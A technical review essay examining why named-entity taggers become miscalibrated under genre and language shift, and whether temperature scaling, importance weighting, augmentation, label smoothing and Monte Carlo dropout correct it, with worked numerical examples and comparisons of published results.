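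Finding likely errors is useful only if they can be corrected. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) studied models that classify the sentiment towards a named person or organisation. In one set of Slovenian news, 90 of the 216 least confident predictions (the bottom 10%) were wrong. Replacing all 216 with a second model's predictions corrected 24 errors but turned 59 correct predictions into wrong ones.

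## Why does calibration fail under shift?

Calibration fails under shift when accuracy falls faster than confidence. If confidence is higher than accuracy in every bin, all the gaps in the expected calibration error (ECE) have the same sign, so

ECE = average confidence − accuracy.

*On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* reports that the GLiNER extractors are overconfident in every bin, with every point of the reliability diagram below the diagonal. If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, the expected calibration error (ECE) is larger than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

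Suppose a tagger is overconfident in every bin, with 90% accuracy and 96% average confidence on the source, so its ECE is 6 points. If accuracy drops to 70% on the target but confidence drops only to 92%, the ECE rises to 22 points. Something similar happened to the OntoNotes newswire tagger on web text.

The identity doesn't explain why confidence stays high. Several mechanisms could be responsible, but researchers have tested few of them on taggers.

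### A different mix of inputs

A tagger calibrated on the source can be miscalibrated on the target even if the correct label for every input stays the same. Suppose a tagger gives many source tokens a confidence of 0.9. Half of them are names after a title such as "Mr", and it labels all of these correctly. The other half lack such a cue, and it labels 80% of them correctly, so its overall accuracy on these tokens is 90%. If the target contains the same two kinds of token in different proportions, the accuracy will no longer be 90%, but the tagger will still give them a confidence of 0.9.

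| Text | Always right | Right 80% of the time | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Target | 10% | 90% | 0.82 |

The tagger is perfectly calibrated on the source and overconfident by 8 points on the target, although it treats each token as before. With a mix of 90 to 10, it would be underconfident, since its accuracy would be 0.98. Overconfidence is more likely in practice because a tagger learns the cues that are common in its source, and a new genre often has fewer of them.

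In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. The extra questions and search queries in the MultiCoNER test sets are a likely example.

The problem cannot arise if the confidence for each input equals the probability that its label is right. In the example, a tagger that assigned confidences of 1.0 and 0.8 to the two kinds of token would be calibrated on any mix of them. Ordinary calibration is a weaker requirement, because it lets overconfidence on some inputs cancel out underconfidence on others that receive the same confidence.

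This safeguard helps less across languages. English and Hindi share hardly any sentences, so the English data cannot show whether the tagger's confidence is right for Hindi inputs.

### Calibration in several domains

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, studied a condition that researchers can check with data from several domains, such as genres or hospitals. They require calibration in each domain separately:

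P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, domain = e) = p, for every domain e and every confidence p that occurs in it.

Here f(X) is the model's probability for a yes-or-no outcome Y, such as whether a tagger's label is right. In one example, a model gives patients in two hospitals a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the model is calibrated on an equal mix of both but not in either hospital alone. It probably relies on features whose meaning differs between the hospitals.

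Wald and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated in every domain, its predictions at a given confidence are equally accurate in all of them. Conversely, if predictions at 0.9 confidence are right 82% of the time in every domain, replacing 0.9 with 0.82 corrects them everywhere. If the accuracy at 0.9 differs between domains, no single correction can do this.

A tagger that is calibrated on each of several domains, such as newswire and broadcast news, is also calibrated on any mixture of them. A tagger calibrated only on the combined data may become miscalibrated when the proportions change.

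Carrying calibration over to a completely new domain requires stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues prove that calibration carries over for linear models with normally distributed features if the training domains are varied and numerous enough. Their classification result requires more than 2d training domains for a model with d unstable features, which are features whose relation to the label changes between domains. The six genres of OntoNotes would therefore be enough for only two unstable features, while BERT's base version represents each token with 768 numbers. Wald and colleagues regard the theory as motivation rather than full justification for using the method in practice.

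Their experiments cover images and toxic comment detection with BERT, but not taggers. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, penalizing miscalibration in each training hospital raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs. For toxic comments, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 80.4%. These results concern accuracy, so they don't directly show that calibration carries over to new domains.

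### Changed label frequencies

A new genre may contain fewer names, or more organisations and fewer people. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the text that goes with each label looks the same as before. If the source probabilities are accurate for each input, Bayes' rule gives the correct target probabilities:

p_target(k | x) ∝ p_source(k | x) · π_target(k) / π_source(k),

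where π(k) is the frequency of label k and the results need rescaling to sum to 1.

*E-NER* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16.8% of words in the CoNLL 2003 newswire belong to entities. Suppose we apply a tagger trained on this text to a genre where the share is only 4%. The table shows what should happen to two predictions if we treat all entity labels as one.

| Prediction | Confidence | Correct probability on the target |
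|---|---|---|
| Part of an entity | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Outside any entity | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Unless the tagger adapts, its confidence is 25 points too high on entities and 8 points too low on words outside them. These errors can cancel out when expected calibration error (ECE) is computed over tokens, but not when it is computed over predicted entities.

The same formula applies to entity types. If organisations become more common and people rarer, the tagger should give names that could be either a higher probability of being organisations than it did on the source data.

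Pure label shift is unlikely in text because the names also change. Company filings often give organisations' full legal names, while news reports tend to shorten them. The formula can therefore get the direction of the change right without giving the correct probability.

None of the main experiments on taggers varies label frequencies alone. Researchers could easily test part of the effect by removing some of the test sentences that contain names and measuring the error again.

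### Changed annotation rules

Two collections can also label the same text differently. Suppose the source guidelines exclude titles from names and the target guidelines include them. In "President Lopez", a tagger trained on the source marks only "Lopez", which is correct under the source guidelines but counts as an error under the target guidelines.

A confidence estimate based on the text alone cannot reflect a change in annotation rules. If 90% of the names a tagger predicts in a text are correct under the source rules and 80% under the target rules, its average confidence is still the same under both. That average must be at least 5 points away from one of the two accuracies, so the ECE is at least 5 points under at least one set of rules.

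The multi-domain theory of Wald and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the domain does not directly influence the label. If it did, they note, the relation between input and label could be arbitrarily different in a new domain. Calibration on any number of source genres would then guarantee nothing about a target with its own guidelines.

Annotation shift is certain to affect measured calibration wherever the guidelines differ, because it changes which predictions count as correct. How much it contributed to the published results is unknown. To measure this, annotators would have to label the same target sentences under both sets of guidelines, which would keep the text and the tagger's confidence fixed.

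Ulmer and colleagues note more generally that it is often hard to determine which kind of shift is taking place.

### Certainty far from the training data

Another common explanation is that neural networks become more certain as inputs move away from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

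1. As long as no unit switches between passing a number on and replacing it, every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula f(x) = Vx + a.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there.
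3. In that region, the score of label k is α · (Vₖ · x) + aₖ, where Vₖ is the label's row in V. If no two rows are identical, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α for almost every x.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in the top label approaches 1.

With two labels whose scores differ by α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

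Some classifiers avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to training examples, give all labels nearly equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data* shows that ReLU networks can avoid the problem too if they have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs.

 As the input moves away from the data, the extra class in that 2023 paper comes to dominate the original ones.

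The proof by Hein and colleagues does not apply directly to current taggers because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. They note that even images don't meet this condition, since pixel values have a fixed range. Taggers don't meet it either, because they read word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up like numbers.

Encoders such as BERT also contain layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer's output stays bounded if its final representation is normalised in this way. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one normalisation layer anywhere. This guarantee relies on assumptions about training, since the paper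 also shows that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still allow unbounded outputs.

A tagger can be nearly certain even when its scores are bounded. Before any learned rescaling, normalisation gives a vector of 768 numbers a length of about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two labels differ by a vector of length 1, their scores can differ by up to 27.7, which is enough to bring the confidence within about a trillionth of 1. The theory therefore can't be used to predict how confident a tagger will be on unfamiliar text.

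Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it loses information about whether all the scores are low. Ulmer and colleagues tested a measure that keeps this information and might have helped if it were useful. For K labels with raw scores z, the measure is K / (K + Σₖ exp(z(k))), which is high when all the scores are low. In their experiments, which included Danish and Finnish taggers, no uncertainty measure was consistently best. This result gives no sign that saturated probabilities are the main problem, although the experiments did not test that separately.

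In the embedding plots of Hashimoto and colleagues, some names from web text fall in regions with few training examples. This suggests that distance from the training data matters, but the plots do not show which predictions are wrong or how confident the tagger is in them. The plots also use t-SNE, which tends to keep close neighbours together on a plane but can distort the distances between groups.

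The plot for English and Hindi weakens the explanation. It shows few regions that contain only Hindi names, yet the calibration error is much higher in Hindi than in English, so good coverage on such a plot does not guarantee good calibration. A better test would measure each name's distance from the training data in the original vectors and check whether overconfidence grows with it. Methods that use such distances to correct confidence can help even if distance is not the cause of overconfidence.

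### Memorised names

A tagger can learn that a particular name usually has a particular type. If "Washington" is almost always a place in the source data, high confidence is justified there. In a target text about a person called Washington, the same association produces a confident mistake. For a name it has never seen, the tagger has to rely on context and spelling.

Taggers do more than recall names they have seen. On one CoNLL test set in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, a baseline that only recalled known names scored 13 for people, 41 for places and 42 for organisations, while three trained systems scored between 79 and 91. Those systems predate BERT, but *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition* (2023) found a similar combination of memory and context in BERT. On requests for music recommendations, its recall was quite high for unseen names and much higher for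 names it had seen.

That study also shows why "unseen" is hard to define for a pretrained model. The training and test sets shared at most 15% of their names, but up to half of the names in the collection appeared in BERT's pretraining data.

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether a tagger's confidence distinguishes familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC for this distinction in three ordinary systems, without the paper's proposed changes.

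| System | Names with typos | Unseen names | Another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Span classifier | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Generative model | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Unseen names affect confidence, but all three systems are often as confident about them as about familiar names. This confidence may be justified, because a system can sometimes label an unseen name correctly from its context. To show overconfidence, the experiment would need to compare confidence with accuracy separately for seen and unseen names.

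Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the overlap between training and test names does not affect calibration. Their evidence comes from data augmentation, which creates extra training sentences by replacing words or names. Many of the generated names were new, but few matched names in the test sets. Overlap increased most for the newswire tagger on telephone data, by 5% of the test names, and ECE there barely changed, from 27.8 to 27.6 points.

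Memorisation remains a plausible cause of overconfidence, but making 5% of the names familiar is too small a change to confirm it or rule it out. If the calibration error were 20 points higher on unseen names than on seen ones, this change would lower the overall ECE by only about 1 point, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.3 points between training runs.

### Words split into many pieces

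Multilingual encoders tend to split words into shorter pieces in languages with little pretraining text. A piece of two or three letters gives little evidence of whether a word is a name, so splitting could lower accuracy.

It could also lower confidence. In individual Danish and Finnish sentences, Ulmer and colleagues observed that uncertainty seemed to rise on word pieces and drop on punctuation. They did not measure whether the rise matched an increase in errors.

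If a system multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces in a name, splitting words into more pieces lowers the product, just as extra words do. This doesn't happen when the system uses only the first piece of each word.

Splitting a name into more subword pieces can push a tagger towards underconfidence. Splitting could explain the overconfidence in Hindi or Bangla only if it reduced accuracy more than confidence, and that it does so is still a guess. A test could take names with the same number of words in one language, group them by number of pieces, and compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

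### Dependent errors within a name

For names of several tokens, calibration also depends on whether the tagger's errors occur together. If the token probabilities are accurate, their product overstates the chance that the whole name is right only when errors coincide less often than chance, and then only slightly. For example, if two labels each have probability 0.90, the product is 0.81, and at least 80% of such names are right. Dependence between errors therefore cannot by itself explain severe overconfidence in names whose token probabilities are high and accurate.

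The dependence matters much more when the token probabilities are too high. For example, a tagger might give each label in a three-token name a confidence of 0.95 when only 85% of the labels are right.

| Errors within the name | Product of confidences | Names entirely right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.857 | 0.614 | 24.3 |
| Always together | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.7 |

A 10-point token-level calibration error can almost disappear or more than double when measured over whole names. The entity-level error could therefore be much higher in a genre where names are longer, or where the tagger more often gets only a boundary wrong, even if the token-level error stays the same.

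This effect follows from arithmetic, but its size in real taggers is unknown. Hashimoto and colleagues report calibration only for whole entities in their genre and language experiments. Token-level errors for the same entities, and how often those errors occur together, would show how much of the increase on a new text comes from the individual labels and how much from combining them.

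## Does rescaling confidence on source data work on the target?

The two main experiments had conflicting results. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues used a correction fitted only on English to remove about two thirds of an English NER tagger's calibration error in other languages. In 2024, Hashimoto and colleagues found that the same correction changed almost nothing, even on text from the tagger's own genre.

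### Fitting a temperature

The number that divides the raw scores in temperature scaling is the temperature, T:

q(k) = exp(z(k) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the tagger less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Rescaling does not change which label has the highest score, so the predicted labels, accuracy and F1 stay the same.

Researchers fit T after training, using labelled sentences that the tagger was not trained on. They choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln q(correct label). Confident mistakes increase this loss sharply. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

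Suppose a tagger chooses between two labels and always scores its chosen label 6 higher than the other. Its confidence is then 0.998. If 98.2% of its source predictions are right, the best temperature is 1.5, which lowers the confidence to 0.982. The table shows this temperature applied to two invented targets.

| Text | Score gap | Share right | Confidence before | Confidence at T = 1.5 | Temperature needed |
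|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6 | 98.2% | 0.998 | 0.982 | 1.5 |
| Target where scores stay high | 6 | 70% | 0.998 | 0.982 | 7.1 |
| Target where scores fall | 3 | 85% | 0.953 | 0.881 | 1.7 |

A temperature fitted on the source works only if the tagger's confidence scores already drop along with its accuracy on the target. It reduces the calibration error from 10 points to 3 where the scores fall, but only from 30 to 28 where they stay high.

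### More flexible corrections

Jiang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three methods that can correct some confidences more than others:

- Histogram binning sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin.
- Beta calibration fits three numbers a, b and c in the formula ln(q / (1 − q)) = a · ln p − b · ln(1 − p) + c, where p is the old probability and q the new one. For two labels, it is the same as temperature scaling if a = b = 1/T and c = 0.
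- Gaussian process calibration passes every raw score through a smooth curve g before the softmax. The data determine the shape of the curve. Temperature scaling is the special case g(z) = z / T.

They fitted all four on English development sentences that they had not used to select the model. The table shows the resulting ECE, in points, for NER with XLM-R large trained on the full English data.

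| Correction | English | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese | Average of seven target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.9 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Beta calibration | 1.0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Gaussian process | 0.9 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Histogram binning | 1.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 5.3 |

In English, the four methods are almost equally good. In Arabic and Chinese, temperature scaling does best and histogram binning worst. Histogram binning's poor result is plausible, because the method assigns each target prediction the accuracy that similar predictions had in English.

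However, XLM-R large is the most favourable case. With XLM-R base, scaling lowers the average NER error in the target languages only from 11.8 to 6.8 points, and the error in Chinese from 19.2 to 13.1. With mBERT, the average falls from 10.9 to 6.1. In part-of-speech tagging with XLM-R large, the average error falls from 10.5 to 6.8. After scaling, the error is usually still much higher in the target languages than in English.

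Scaling can also overcorrect. When mBERT was trained on only 100 English sentences, its calibration error on NER was 11.0 points in English but 5.2 in German. The temperature fitted on English data cut the English error to 2.6 points but raised the German error to 7.1.

### The 2024 result

Hashimoto and colleagues looked for the best temperature between 0.001 and 5 on the development sentences of each source. The table shows some of their results.

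| Trained on | Tested on | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | Newswire | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Newswire | Web | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Broadcast conversation | Web | 57.5 | 57.7 |
| Telephone | Telephone | 31.2 | 28.0 |
| English | English | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| English | Hindi | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| English | Bangla | 49.6 | 48.9 |

The telephone tagger's result on its own genre is the only one in the whole experiment that changes by more than 1.5 points.

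The comparison is flawed because the scaled and unscaled results seem to come from separately trained taggers. Scaling cannot change the predicted labels, yet the telephone tagger's F1 on newswire, for example, is 46.1% without scaling and 48.9% with it. Differences of less than a point may therefore be chance, but this noise is far too small to hide a ten-point improvement like the one Jiang and colleagues found in Arabic.

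Scaling also failed for the newswire tagger on newswire, so the shift itself can't explain the failure here. Four other differences between the experiments might explain it.

### Tokens or entities

One difference is that the successful 2022 results seem to be token-level, while those of 2024 are entity-level. Jiang and colleagues also report entity-level results, from the experiment that treats every short span of text as a candidate entity. The table compares the two measures for taggers trained on the full English data without a CRF.

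| Tested on | Token-level ECE, before → after scaling | Span-level ECE, before → after scaling | Span-level ECE, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.0 → 0.9 | 5.5 → 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 8.9 → 3.2 | 9.6 → 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Arabic | 17.0 → 6.3 | 14.6 → 13.8 | 8.8 |
| Chinese | 13.3 → 3.5 | 9.0 → 8.3 | 4.0 |

Scaling does little for spans, even in English. Gaussian process calibration has a lower error than scaling in 47 of the 48 combinations of language, training size and output layer. The exception is an Arabic tagger with a CRF and 100 training sentences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a span's probability combines several label probabilities, and that correcting such combinations requires a more flexible function than dividing by one number.

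How they sampled the spans may also have contributed, since the sampling can make even an accurate probability look too low. If they fitted the corrections on spans sampled in the same way, the more flexible method may partly have learned to compensate for the sampling. They do not say whether they did this or which encoder they used.

This comparison supports the idea that scaling works less well on entities, but it can't fully explain the 2024 result. Multiplying token probabilities amplifies the effect of temperature. If scaling lowers each label's confidence from 0.99 to 0.95, the product for a three-token name falls from 0.97 to 0.86. For the ECE on Hindi to stay at 46.8 points, the temperature must have left most entity confidences nearly unchanged. This could happen if T was close to 1 or if the score gaps were very large. With a gap of 12, a temperature of 1.5 lowers confidence only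 from 0.99999 to 0.9997.

### The outside label

The fitting loss is an average over all tokens, most of which lie outside any named entity. In this invented example with two labels, the outside tokens are already calibrated but the entity tokens are overconfident.

| Tokens | Number | Score gap | Share right | Confidence before | Confidence at T = 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside names | 900 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.998 | 0.991 |
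| In names | 100 | 3 | 80% | 0.953 | 0.914 |

Fitting on the entity tokens alone would give a temperature of about 2.2. Fitting on all tokens gives only 1.27, because a higher temperature would increase the loss on the 900 outside tokens by more than it reduced the loss on the entity tokens. At 1.27, the error on entity tokens falls only from 15 to 11 points, and the outside tokens become slightly underconfident.

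Event extraction gives some evidence that this happens in practice. On ACE, Jiang and colleagues fitted temperatures of only 1.11 and 1.12 for finding spans, although the calibration errors were very large. With XLM-R, scaling lowered the error from 36.8 to 32.6 points in English and from 67.4 to 62.4 in Arabic, counting only labels that mark part of a span. Jiang and colleagues attribute the irregular results on ACE to its sparse annotations, on which the English model is already very accurate. A loss dominated by easy tokens outside any span would produce the same pattern.

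Scaling can still help when a large share of tokens are outside tokens. On OntoNotes as a whole, Dawkins and Nejadgholi fitted a temperature of 1.28 for their DistilBERT tagger. This scaling lowered the token-level ECE from 2.0 to 0.9 points and the region-balanced error, which gives every range of confidence equal weight, from 9.3 to 2.5.

They also tried to fix this with a fitting loss that gives rare labels more weight. Its region-balanced error was lower than that of ordinary scaling in three of their six tests and higher in the other three. On social media text, the weighted loss raised the error from 9.9 points to 11.6, while ordinary scaling lowered it to 5.8.

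Another option is to fit the temperature only on predictions of the classes that matter, as *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) describes for medical images. Because a temperature never changes the top label, the selection stays the same during fitting. For a tagger, one could fit the temperature only on tokens that the tagger labels as part of a name. This would calibrate the confidence of extracted names better, but it would ignore the names that the tagger misses.

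### Different data and training

The datasets differ too. Jiang and colleagues used WikiAnn for NER, while Hashimoto and colleagues used OntoNotes and MultiCoNER. The DistilBERT result shows that scaling can work on OntoNotes, at least for tokens, so the corpus alone does not explain the failure there.

MultiCoNER may be different, because its English test set contains far more questions and search queries than its training set. If the 800 development sentences resemble the training set, a temperature fitted on them may not suit the queries. That could explain why scaling did not help even in English.

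Hashimoto and colleagues probably searched for the temperature well enough. They tried 100 values, which should be plenty for a single parameter, and their range, which goes up to 5, includes all the NER temperatures that Jiang and colleagues list (1.47 to 2.01).

How the taggers were trained could matter more. A tagger may be less overconfident on its development data if training stops early, and its best temperature would then be close to 1. Both teams used early stopping, but the details differ. Jiang and colleagues also used separate sentences for fitting the temperature and for selecting the model, while Hashimoto and colleagues describe only one development set per source.

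The differing F1 scores could also mean that the temperature was already in place during training. The network could then cancel it by learning proportionally larger scores, so scaling would have no effect and F1 would vary as it does between any two training runs. This is only a guess, because Hashimoto and colleagues describe scaling as a step after training.

The published results therefore rule out the change of genre or language as the main reason for the disagreement, and entity-level measurement as the only one. They don't show whether the outside label, the development data or the training is responsible. The fitted temperatures would narrow this down, but Hashimoto and colleagues do not report them. A temperature near 1 would point to the loss or the development data, while a high one would mean that the gaps between scores are too large for scaling to make much difference. Measuring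 token-level and entity-level ECE on the same predictions, before and after scaling, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

### A temperature of 38

A large fall in ECE doesn't always mean that the confidences have become useful. On BETTER, the other event extraction task, Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 38.45 for finding spans with XLM-R base. They report that scaling lowered XLM-R's ECE on this task from 39.8 to 18.7 points in English and from 57.3 to 8.3 in Arabic.

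Suppose the tagger chooses among the labels B, I and O, and the top score is 10 higher than the other two. Its confidence is 0.9999. Dividing the scores by 38.45 shrinks the gap to 0.26, and the confidence drops to 0.39, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. Any original gap between 0 and 10 now gives a confidence between 0.33 and 0.39. To reach a confidence of 0.95, the tagger would need an original gap of about 140.

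When all confidences are nearly the same, the ECE is roughly the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy. If every confidence is 0.38, and 57% of the English labels and 30% of the Arabic ones are right, the ECE is 19 points in English and 8 in Arabic. These accuracies are invented, but they give ECEs close to the published ones. The tagger would look better calibrated in Arabic only because its accuracy there is closer to 0.38.

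Such a tagger may still rank its predictions well, since small differences in confidence remain, but ECE doesn't measure ranking. Temperatures this high are rare. All those that Jiang and colleagues list are below 4, apart from the two for finding spans on BETTER, where mBERT's was 10.94.

### Labelled examples from the target

With labelled target sentences, one can fit the temperature on the target directly instead of assuming that the source temperature works there. This takes very little data because temperature scaling has only one parameter, as *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out.

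In the first table, the target with high scores needs a temperature of 7.1 because only 70% of its predictions are right. With 100 labelled predictions, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the fitted confidence would typically be off by about 5 points, compared with 28 for the source temperature. But getting 100 predicted names can require a lot of text in a genre with few names, such as telephone conversations.

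Dawkins and Nejadgholi tested two taggers that they had calibrated on labelled data from the target. They trained one on broadcast news and calibrated it on telephone conversations. They trained the other on telephone conversations and calibrated it on all of OntoNotes. The table also includes their method, region-dependent scaling. All errors are token-level and given in points.

| Measure | No correction | Ordinary scaling | Region-dependent scaling |
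|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news → telephone, ECE | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Broadcast news → telephone, region-balanced error | 5.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Telephone → all of OntoNotes, ECE | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Telephone → all of OntoNotes, region-balanced error | 9.7 | 7.8 | 4.1 |

Ordinary temperature scaling has only a modest effect, with temperatures of 1.09 and 1.10. On the telephone conversations, it lowers the ECE but not the region-balanced error. This may again be due to the outside label, since names are rare in these conversations.

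Region-dependent scaling uses a higher temperature for more confident predictions. With h as the original confidence and T₀ as the ordinary temperature, it sets

T(h) = 1 + m · h, with m = (T₀ − 0.9) / 0.89.

The method works better than ordinary scaling in both tests, but part of the gain may come from a higher temperature overall rather than from making the temperature depend on confidence. The formula for m is a rough approximation that assumes a high proportion of very confident predictions. It sets m to 0.11 even when T₀ is 1, so the method softens the most confident predictions of a tagger that needs no correction. With a T₀ of 1.09, most tokens get a temperature of about 1.2. A fair test would compare the method with a constant temperature of 1.2.

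Dawkins and Nejadgholi did not test the same taggers with a temperature fitted on source data, so their results do not show how much the target labels helped. They also did not measure entity-level error. It is still unknown whether a small labelled sample makes confidence scores for extracted names reliable in a new genre, which is the main question for a user.

### Unlabelled target text

Unlabelled text from the target is usually easy to get. Importance weighting uses it to decide which labelled source examples should count most when fitting the correction. Each source example x gets the weight

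w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

so examples that are more typical of the target count more. According to *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), the weighted calibration loss on the source then equals the calibration loss on the target, provided that the same input has the same label probabilities in both.

This would solve the earlier example of a tagger that gives two kinds of token a confidence of 0.9 but is always right on one and right 80% of the time on the other. Each kind makes up half of these tokens in the source, but their shares in the target are 10% and 90%. The weights are then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the weighted accuracy on the source is

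0.5 · 0.2 · 1.0 + 0.5 · 1.8 · 0.8 = 0.82,

which is exactly the accuracy on the target. The correction would lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.82 without any target labels.

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* trains a second classifier to tell source from target examples and calibrates it too. If this classifier is trained on equal amounts of both and gives an example a probability s of coming from the source, the example's weight is (1 − s) / s. An example with s = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.11, and one with s = 0.2 gets a weight of 4. According to *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), this method and a similar one called TransCal then choose the temperature that minimises the weighted calibration error.

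The method has limits for text. A classifier can distinguish English from Hindi almost perfectly, so nearly every English sentence would get a weight close to 0. Weighting could work across languages only if it used the encoder's vectors and these overlapped between the languages. Even within one language, the weights can't account for different annotation rules.

A search of the literature found no test of importance-weighted calibration on sequence taggers, and the closest evidence concerns accuracy. In *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014) trained part-of-speech taggers on Wall Street Journal text and tested them on web answers, reviews, emails, weblogs and newsgroups. They weighted each training sentence by a classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the target. None of their variants improved accuracy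 significantly. They then tried 500 sets of random weights from each of three distributions, and none of those helped either.

Plank and colleagues attribute most of the errors to unseen words, which made up 11.5% of the Wall Street Journal test data and between 22% and 30% of the five targets. Adding information from Wiktionary about possible word classes, which helps only with unseen words, improved accuracy significantly on all five targets.

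This negative result might not carry over to calibration. Weighting can't teach a tagger the part of speech of a word that never occurs in the source data. But estimating how often the tagger is wrong on unseen words only requires some such words in the source development data, and weighting could make these count more. The estimate would still be too optimistic if the unseen words in emails are harder to tag than those in newspapers. Plank and colleagues also conclude that the shift between their domains is probably not limited to the mix of inputs, in which case weighted calibration loses its guarantee too.

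## Do other training methods, or distance from the training data, help out of domain?

Temperature scaling only stretches or compresses the scores a tagger already produces. Other methods change how the tagger learns, average several predictions, or compare each word with the training data. Most lower calibration error slightly on the source genre and hardly at all on a new one. The main exception is a nearest-neighbour correction, which cut a broadcast news tagger's calibration error on newswire by more than half.

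### Extra training sentences

In their 2024 experiments on genres and languages, Hashimoto and colleagues tested four kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training sentences. Applied to "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich.", the four kinds work as follows:

- Token replacement swaps random tokens for others with the same label in the training data. "Joined" could become any word outside a name, such as "green".
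- Entity replacement swaps a whole name for another of the same type, so "Siemens" might become "General Motors".
- Synonym replacement takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, so "joined" might become "entered".
- Masked-entity replacement hides the names, and a language model fills in new ones that suit the sentence and the entity type.

None of these methods slows the finished tagger down, because all the extra work happens before or during training.

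### Label smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout

The same experiments include two older methods. Label smoothing changes the training target. Instead of a probability of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, the target for each of the K labels is

y′(k) = (1 − ε) · y(k) + ε / K.

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and OntoNotes' 37 labels, the target is 0.903 for the correct label and 0.003 for each of the others. The tagger matches this target when the correct label scores 5.8 higher than each of the others. Larger gaps increase the training loss, whereas in ordinary training they always reduce it.

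Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves it on during testing and averages repeated predictions. Hashimoto and colleagues ran each sentence through the tagger 20 times. If 15 runs give B-ORG a probability of 0.99 and five give it 0.01, the average falls to 0.745, but if all 20 runs make the same mistake with a probability of 0.99, the average is still 0.99. The repeated runs also increased the time needed for the English MultiCoNER test sentences from 15 seconds to 272.

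### Results on other genres and languages

The table gives average entity-level ECEs in points, calculated from the published results. The first two columns cover the taggers trained on broadcast conversation, broadcast news and newswire. "Other genres" means the five that each tagger was not trained on.

| Method | Three taggers, own genre | Three taggers, other genres | Telephone tagger, own genre | Telephone tagger, other genres |
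|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 29.0 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Label smoothing | 14.3 | 29.0 | 26.5 | 37.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| Token replacement | 14.2 | 29.5 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Entity replacement | 14.1 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| Synonym replacement | 13.8 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 37.1 |
| Masked-entity replacement | 13.5 | 30.1 | 25.7 | 36.7 |

For the first three taggers, no method lowers the average error on other genres. Masked-entity replacement does best on their own genres and worst on the others.

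Of the four augmentation methods, only masked-entity replacement calibrates the tagger better than temperature scaling, label smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout within every genre. Token replacement leaves the tagger worse calibrated than no correction in three of the six genres, and label smoothing beats three of the four augmentation methods on telephone conversations. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that, within a genre, augmentation is consistently better calibrated than the other three approaches.

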